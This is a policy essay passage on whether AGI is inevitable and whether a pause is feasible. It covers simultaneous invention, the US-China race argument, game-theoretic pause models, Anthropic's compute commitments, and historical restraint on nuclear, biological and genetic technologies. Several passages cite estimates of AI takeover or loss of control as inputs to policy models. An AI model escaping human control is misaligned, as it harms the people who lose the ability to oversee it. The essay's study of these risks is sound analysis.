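### What simultaneous invention can show

The best evidence for determinism is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for nearly identical telephones. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that multiple discovery was normal and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

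These cases show that the necessary knowledge and materials existed and that more than one person could put them together. In every case somebody also had enough money and permission, so the cases don't show that the invention would have come without either. An invention that nobody could afford, or that every government had suppressed, would not be on the list.

The jet engine, another of Mechanize's examples, shows how funding can affect when a technology arrives. Frank Whittle patented a design in Britain in 1930, but the Air Ministry would not fund it, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 over a £5 fee. Hans von Ohain started later but had the backing of the German aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Von Ohain's engine flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941. A determinist will correctly point out that the world had jets by 1939 anyway, but official indifference delayed Britain's by years.

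The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) as a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand ripe apples on a tree. About 370 apples are grasped by one person, about 260 by two or more, and about 370 by no one. Simultaneous discoveries can therefore be common even when more than a third of the discoveries that are ready to be made are missed. With an average of *m* pickers per apple, the share left on the tree is about e^(−m), which is 5 per cent with 3,000 pickers and 61 per cent with 500. The number of pickers depends largely on funding and permission.

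Researchers can choose where to look, and they try again every year. This supports the determinist's claim that AGI will eventually be built, but it doesn't tell us when. Suppose one attempt succeeds every year on average, so that the average wait for the discovery is one year. If a ban reduced the rate to one success every twenty years, the average wait would be twenty years, though the discovery would still be certain in the end.

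Mechanize's founders also apply the argument to language models. They infer from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that developers use new capacity quickly when they are free to do so. But the chips existed because customers were paying for them, and OpenAI could use them because investors paid and no law prevented it. No government could have stopped Hall from making his first aluminium in a woodshed at his family's home. A frontier training run would be easier to prevent because it needs a large data centre.

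The essay's other evidence is that separate societies developed similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies after more than 10,000 years apart. The essay also lists the wheel, which Drago examines in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys. The Maya built wide, straight roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts.

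Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. He concludes that societies do choose among the technologies open to them, or at least that the best one does not always win. A determinist could reply that carts would have come into use within a few more centuries, but Drago calls that reply unfalsifiable. Dafoe's theory explains the case better than Mechanize's, because if no neighbour had carts, nobody lost a war or a market for lack of them. Without that competitive pressure, a useful and well-understood device could go unused for centuries.

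### Replies to the determinists

The journalist Lovely, whose book *Obsolete* followed in 2026, argued in The Guardian in 2025 that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. He wrote that powerful forces influence those choices, but that people can change these forces and have done so before. This is a good answer to anyone who treats invention as a law of nature, but a weaker one to Dafoe, who agrees that people make all the choices. Individual choices can add up to an outcome nobody chose, as they do in a traffic jam. Dafoe worries that campaigners with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort where the system cancels it out.

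The traffic jam also shows what Lovely gets right, since a city can shrink it by charging drivers to enter the centre. Drago gives the larger example of wind and solar power, which could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time. Governments subsidised them and investors funded them until they could. A determinist can reply that they spread widely only when they became cheap, and that fossil fuels still produce much of the world's electricity. But subsidies helped make wind and solar cheap, so a political choice changed which technology had the advantage. Mechanize treats that advantage as fixed in its argument about robots and vacuum cleaners.

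Borretti's main reason for doubting that AGI is inevitable is that so few companies, researchers and countries are involved in developing it. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, which have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. So few researchers can do the work that they keep moving between the same employers, and only the United States and China are in the race.

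His count leaves out Google, whose Gemini models are also at or near the frontier. Even a correct count would show only who is ahead now. DeepSeek's cheap model of early 2025 showed that a company outside the leading group can follow quickly. If the leaders stopped for good, others could still reach AGI years later, perhaps with cheaper chips and better methods. The concentration is therefore weak evidence that AGI will never arrive, but much stronger evidence that a few decisions could change when it does.

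Borretti also objects that the trends people cite for AI would equally support other futures, such as humans enhancing their own bodies or uploading their minds to computers. Some of those futures exclude each other, so the trends cannot make all of them inevitable. The same objection applies to Dafoe's long-run trends. We can predict from a steady rise in computing power that computers will get faster, but not what people will run on them. MacKenzie also found that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling.

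Another objection is that a few people and events have outsized effects on history. By the usual account, Vasily Arkhipov refused in 1962 to approve launching a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine under American depth charges. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Had either man decided differently, there might be no AI industry today. Drago's examples from AI are Google's decision to publish the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed.

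Determinists have several answers. Bostrom's conjecture already allows for nuclear war, which could effectively end technological development. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, reports the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that more prominent scientists took part in more simultaneous discoveries. Lord Kelvin took part in 30. On Kelly's account, great scientists work on the most important next steps, where they have the most competitors. This suggests that the most famous people in a field are often the easiest to replace. *Human agency at stake*, which accepts Mechanize's idea of a tech tree, goes further and holds that the laws of economic development do not depend on who is in power.

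Simonton's finding concerns discoveries, though, and many of the decisions that matter for AI are about whether to fund, permit or release something. We can infer little from Kelvin's record about how many people would have released ChatGPT in November 2022. Drago thinks choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer, and cites a tenfold fall since 2020 in experts' estimates of the time left. But forecasts also shorten when forecasters learn they had misjudged what was already on its way, so the fall doesn't show how much any one decision contributed. A speedup of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades, given how quickly competitors built similar products.

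Dafoe gives individuals more weight than his theory might suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of the people involved, and that he joined DeepMind partly to advise its founders. The two views are compatible, because competition may roughly determine which technologies exist in a century even if a few people determine what happens in the next five years.

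Kulveit makes a more basic objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He argues that Mechanize's founders ignore the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. A civilisation that could form intentions as a whole could choose which technologies to develop. A determinist would answer that no such civilisation exists, and that one which appears in 2100 cannot stop AGI in 2030. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a feasible choice. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* blames the drive towards AGI on forces including money, military rivalry and the belief that technological progress is inevitable. The AI Now Institute also blames that belief. Restraint would be more feasible if enough ministers and executives gave it up, but the money and the rivalry would remain.

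### What would count against each claim

Nothing observed in our lifetimes could strictly refute the claim that people will eventually build AGI, because the claim sets no deadline. Confidence in it should still fall if a ban survived several changes of government in every country able to break it, with no sign that the means of breaking it were getting cheaper. It should also fall if progress stagnated for decades despite heavy spending, which would suggest that AGI is far harder to build than its developers think. Someone whose confidence would not fall at all in either case is no longer relying on evidence.

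The claim that AGI will come soon is the easiest to test, as long as it includes a date and a definition. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, Vinge's forecast will have failed. A halt would make forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown untestable, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong. Evidence against a forecast may also appear before its date. If AI companies' revenue stopped growing, or METR found that AI had stopped speeding up AI research, anyone expecting AGI in 2027 should move their forecast to a later date.

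One clear counterexample would refute the claim that no feasible choice changes when or how people build AGI. Anthropic's postponed training run is a small candidate, but it counts only if it delays the capability itself rather than just one company's product. A better test would be a binding limit on several developers. Researchers could compare the growth of AI abilities before the limit, during it and after it ended. If progress caught up with its old trend within months every time, that would support Dafoe's picture of a system that pushes back. If it stayed well behind for years, the limit would have delayed AGI. The equivalent test for the form AI takes is whether a country that restricted AI replacements for workers, and paid for tools that assist them, could keep up with countries that did neither.

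Such tests are fair only if both sides agree beforehand on what is feasible and which technologies offer a decisive advantage. Otherwise a determinist can call every successful restraint unimportant, as Drago complains, and an opponent can blame every failed one on a lack of will.

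## The race argument: if one developer stops, another continues

Many people who would accept a halt in principle reject it because they expect a rival to carry on. On 8 September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, reported the remark. AI executives say much the same about each other. In full, the argument runs:

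1. Rivals are close behind.
2. They would not stop if the leader did.
3. Coming second is worse than taking the risk of racing.
4. So a developer that stops alone loses its lead and gains nothing.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the stop lasts longer than the developer's lead. A developer a year ahead could stop for six months and still be first.

### How close the rivals are

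The lead among American companies is short and keeps changing hands. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thought Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's for much of the third quarter of 2026, then went clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. He expected that lead to last at least until OpenAI's next release. A company that stopped alone for three months could easily lose first place.

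China is further behind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the American lead at about four to eight months in August 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, puts it at six or seven. Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. According to Brookings, they have worked on efficiency to compensate. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing Chinese companies from evading the controls and copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would profit from both measures.

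Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. The strongest now come mostly from Chinese companies, so they trail the American frontier by at least as much as the best Chinese models do, roughly six months or more. During a halt, anyone with enough chips could keep training them.

People disagree about whether six months is a big lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better. Some of those policies would widen the lead by speeding up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what pacing should slow. If no lead is ever large enough, the first premise is no longer a claim about China's progress, and no measurement could change anyone's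 mind about it.

### Rivals who copy

Estimates of China's lag apply while America keeps advancing and China keeps learning from it. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would therefore slow China too. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have no better ones to distil from and no new American methods to use. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, although it is only four to eight months behind.

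ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save effort. Besides distilling, they can adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same practice environments more cheaply, read American researchers' posts, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this China would be 13 or 14 months behind. That figure measures how far China would trail American companies that keep advancing, whereas the year in the AI Futures estimate is the time China would need to catch up if they stopped. Both estimates imply that following the Americans is worth about half a year to China.

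The effect on the American lead depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept building but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for the material they take from those models, and ChinaTalk thinks the true gap would probably persist or even grow. Limits on compute, or on using AI to do AI research, would take away part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing a share of compute sets a company back less than one might expect. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a rule that halves it causes a single six-month delay that does not grow each year. Six months is still most of today's lead, so the rule would be hard to defend if China did not slow down as well.

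The reply has limits. A halt might hardly slow Chinese companies in the first months, because they could go on copying existing American models. Once they caught up they would have nobody to follow, but by then they would be in front. The estimates also come from a period when they could follow American companies cheaply. A Chinese company that could no longer do so might spend more on its own research and do better than its record suggests.

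The risk of theft somewhat strengthens the case for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues say American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if those companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the United States could have a larger lead when it mattered most.

On these estimates, a country that stops alone gains something, but not for long. Lifland and colleagues would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. To illustrate the possible gain, they suppose a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover at full speed, and about 40 per cent with careful regulation while the United States stays ahead. These numbers are only an example, and 40 per cent would still be appalling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,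 Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

### Whether China would carry on

The United States has never halted AGI development, so nobody has seen how China would respond. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, has pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba. In September 2025 he announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. No American company had stopped, so his plan shows only that Alibaba would not stop while its competitors were racing.

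Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's for the next decade and trying to win on applications, by putting weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting first. The blog infers that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence. If that is right, China has little reason to race towards superintelligence alone, but also little reason to sign a treaty against it. If America stopped, China would probably continue, at a pace that depended partly on what it could copy.

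### Two games

American politicians of both parties warn about coming second. The Democratic senator Chuck Schumer has said that a country behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere", a remark quoted in a critique of the race in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Another Lawfare article gives the fear in its strongest form, though its writers think the race is misguided: coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out with an opponent whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance.

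The third premise compares this danger with the danger of losing control of the AI. The tables below use game theory to show why the comparison matters. Two states, A and B, each choose to stop or race. The first number in each cell is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other stops:

| | B stops | B races |
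|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A also does better by racing (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promising to stop does not help, because each would break its promise even if it trusted the other to keep one. Only a change to the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can help.

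In an assurance game, each state would most like both to stop:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to stop if B stops and to race if B races. Both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Inspections and a history of kept promises could be enough to move them from racing to stopping.

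The two tables differ only in whether a state prefers winning alone to a joint stop. A state will probably prefer to win if it expects to control its superintelligence, but it may prefer a joint stop if it thinks the winner may well lose control. Bessent's remark fits both games, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in each. To find out which game he thinks he is playing, someone would have to ask him what he would do if China stopped.

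### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad losing control must be before a state prefers to stop. In the paper's model, two states competing to build superintelligence each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which ruins both states. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but safely.

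The answer depends on these quantities:

- *C*, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- *W*, the winner's advantage, so that a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*;
- *r*, the chance that a racer loses control if it wins, here 0.15;
- *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence;
- *p*, a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, which is higher for the state with the lead.

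A state should pause, given that its rival pauses, if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))(1 − *p*) − 1.

It should pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)(1 − *p*) − 1.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
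| Same, but more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first case, but a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first case, but a 30 per cent risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the first case, the states face a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses while its rival races will probably lose, and then it still suffers the rival's accident.

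Suppose instead that one state has a lead and would win 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. In the first case, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, since it would probably still win. The rival should race unless *C* is at least 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent. Roussel and colleagues use the name Subversion for this outcome, in which the leader pauses and the rival races. It is probably the outcome American officials fear, though in the model the leader accepts it knowingly, because pausing is still its best choice.

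Anyone who counts losing control as human extinction would presumably put *C* far above 9, and under this model should stop even if China did not. No government has stopped. Perhaps officials think the risk is far below 15 per cent, or expect they could reduce it without stopping. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing public letters, opinion polls and safety summits since 2023. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is weak evidence about the Chinese government.

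One important assumption in the model favours a moratorium: that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe, so two states that both pause still get a winner and never a catastrophe. If some danger remained after a pause, a joint pause would be worth less than in the model. The 15 per cent figure is only loosely connected to racing, because Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys that asked researchers about bad outcomes from AI in general.

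Another assumption makes stopping alone look harder. A single number, *r*, sets both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it makes the racer. Doubling the risk to 30 per cent therefore also makes a reckless rival faster, which raises the threshold for stopping alone from 8.9 to 21.3. In reality, carelessness might add a lot of danger but very little speed.

Roussel and colleagues list further limits. In their model, states move only once, know exactly how far apart they are in the race, and have no elections or internal quarrels, and the race ends when one state succeeds. They expect a third competitor to make a stable pause less likely, and uncertainty about who is ahead to make it more likely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. None of this affects the main result that rivalry alone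 doesn't imply a state does best to race.

### Money already promised

Companies also have a reason to keep going because they have promised to spend enormous sums on compute. Anthropic's promises are the best documented because it filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Before the filing, The Information estimated them at up to $517 billion (cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues). The Wall Street Journal put the cloud agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years (quoted by Zvi), and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, writes of a "$441 billion asterisk" on a thriving business.

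IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains why other totals for these commitments differ. Reuters used an earlier confidential draft and reported at least $518 billion over a decade. It said that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 per cent of this or had to pay for it even if the compute went unused. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including spending that may never happen. Anthropic redacted the official total.

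Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year. To pay for the chips it needs to keep growing. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out. If Anthropic stopped training while OpenAI continued, it would probably lose customers to better models and still owe the same bills. Zvi reads the prospectus as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and that it will not pace the frontier alone. (The delay to its next training run, which it announced a month later, is a small exception.)

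A halt that applied to every company would cost Anthropic much less than halting alone. According to Tom's Hardware, less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research, training and internal use. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. It also said that customers wanted more compute than it had. During a general halt to training, it could rent much of its research capacity to them, and no rival could train a better model to draw them away.

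Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Zvi. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed in November. Together, these sums would cover the average yearly cost of the five largest deals for about two years, even with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford a halt of some months. During a halt of several years, it would need to earn about 50% more than it did in the third quarter just to pay for those five deals, and would have to do so with ageing models.

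Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. A halt would also reduce what these suppliers earn from their stakes and data centres, and both have far more influence over governments than a start-up does.

### Who could stop a company

Anthropic's board could stop a training run tomorrow. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, but the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and Zvi says they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. In practice the decision belongs to the founders, but they could not stop OpenAI or cancel the payments.

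Public shareholders could not outvote the founders, and the shares that Amazon and Google hold carry no ordinary votes. But investors can refuse to provide more money. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the English Parliament's old power to deny the king funds. They also argue that large pension and sovereign funds have a reason to be careful, because they own shares in almost every big company that uses AI and would lose money on all of them if AI went badly wrong. However, refusing funds works slowly against a company that already has so much money.

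Outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, even at companies that have promised them employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting them block very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the evaluators, so no company could punish them for an unwelcome decision.

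Since no company wants to be bound alone, the contract's stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed. This would work well in an assurance game, where each signatory is willing to stop once the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a company would still gain by leaving, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing a costly stop might withdraw or move the work abroad.

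Only a government can bind every company in its territory, including those that would never sign an agreement. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could order its companies to slow down now with almost no preparation, though some versions of the order might need an act of Congress. No US company could then take another's customers by carrying on, and ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies. But the companies would still owe payments for compute, so lawmakers would have to decide whether shareholders, suppliers or taxpayers should bear the loss.

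## Technologies that were held back, and for how long

Researchers have searched for valuable technologies that people could have developed but chose not to, and have found dozens, although some examples are much better than others. There would be few such cases if competition always led people to develop valuable technologies.

### Three collections of cases

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, has the broadest collection of cases. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His examples include the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, an early Soviet version of the internet, and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built. He also includes long delays that nobody chose. The flying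 shuttle, for example, appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving cloth for five thousand years, apparently because nobody had noticed such a simple improvement. In a longer list, Maas uses his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it transfers to AGI.

He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect if everybody followed only their own interests. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited people who wanted to go touring, but the poor range of early batteries is probably a better explanation.

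Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her list includes fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that valuable technologies can go undeveloped even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that people make real choices about technology and that the economic pressure on them is weaker than most people think.

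AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has the strictest standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then investigates the promising ones. By October 2023, it had investigated geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

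AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social norms can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars a year or more, especially when enforceable rules back them up. It also finds that a few respected scientists can greatly influence these norms. For example, geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to limit global warming, was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

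### Genes, clones and edited embryos

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the summer of 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Rogers (2023) calls the letter a first in the history of science. Its signatories could not enforce it, but as far as anyone knows, nobody defied it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made such precautions a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed most of them over the next several years.

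The moratorium lasted about seven months. The rules that followed lasted longer, but researchers obeyed them less consistently. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it. A year later Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria, so the episode probably delayed the technology by a year or two at most. Scientists had set their own rules, which probably explains why the rules let them continue their work. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise Asilomar as a model of expert-led regulation, which later organisers copied for AI.

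Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning children, and nobody is known to have cloned one since. Most countries with relevant laws also forbid heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that so few countries pursue genetic modification of humans, since it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to abstain. A 1997 European treaty does forbid heritable editing, but neither the United States nor China belongs to it. This restraint was mostly organisational, because laws, hospitals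 and ethics boards kept people from using published methods.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to every state that joined. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used new recombinant DNA methods to make more dangerous microbes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn how large the programme was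 until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspection system. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), inspection is difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and because an inspector looking for weapons may also learn a company's trade secrets. Negotiations on an inspection system failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality. The ban therefore worked best on countries that saw little use for biological weapons.

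Governments failed to stop the invention of nuclear weapons but did much better at limiting their spread. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. His efforts had limited or ambiguous success, according to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

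The United States also tried to restrict knowledge. Under its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear technology is secret from the moment anyone produces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites this "born secret" rule as a precedent for restricting AI research. The precedent is not encouraging, since the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

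Controlling material worked better, because producing enriched uranium or plutonium is hard to hide. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, lets states without the bomb run civil reactors if they accept inspections. The superpowers also promised to defend their allies, which gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* calls the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 the first blow to the arms control system that emerged at the end of the Cold War.

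Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states are known or believed to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. So 68 to 74 per cent of the programmes did not produce a bomb. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a programme, and a government that only discussed the bomb gave up much less than one that had started to build it.

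Which nuclear activities governments could ban also depended partly on which ones they could detect. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left underground tests legal. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen international nuclear agreements have required verification, compared with only two major agreements in the rest of arms control since the Second World War.

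### Reactors and supersonic airliners

Civil nuclear power is the best-documented case of countries giving up a valuable technology. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares countries that could all have built reactors but made different choices. France chose to build them after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Fukushima also led Germany to phase out nuclear power, and it closed its last plants in April 2023.

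The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The country has completed only two commercial reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia and both started in 2013.

Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage, and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

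In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing, after protests about noise and cost. In 1973 US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed off many of the best routes. Britain and France flew their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, across the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since. The ban had been in place for more than fifty years when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025.

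| Case | What people held back | Who held it back | Main lever | How long it held | Who broke it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Leading biologists, then funders | Knowledge | Seven months, then several years of rules | Nobody known during the moratorium; a San Francisco laboratory broke the later rules |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Births of cloned or edited children | Legislatures, regulators and scientists | Organisation | Cloning: since 1997; editing: until 2018 | He Jiankui, for editing |
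| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Nixon, then members of the convention | Organisation | United States: since 1969 | The Soviet Union, from the start |
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more states | The superpowers and members of the treaty | Material and incentives | Since 1970, with exceptions | North Korea broke it; India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out |
| Civil nuclear power | New plants, and existing ones in Italy and Germany | Voters, governments and regulators | Organisation and incentives | Italy: since 1990; United States: 35 years without a new start that led to a finished reactor | France, China and others kept building |
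| Supersonic passenger flight | Boeing's airliner and flights over land | Congress and regulators | Incentives | More than fifty years over American land | Britain, France and briefly the Soviet Union flew their own airliners |

### Restraint or lack of demand

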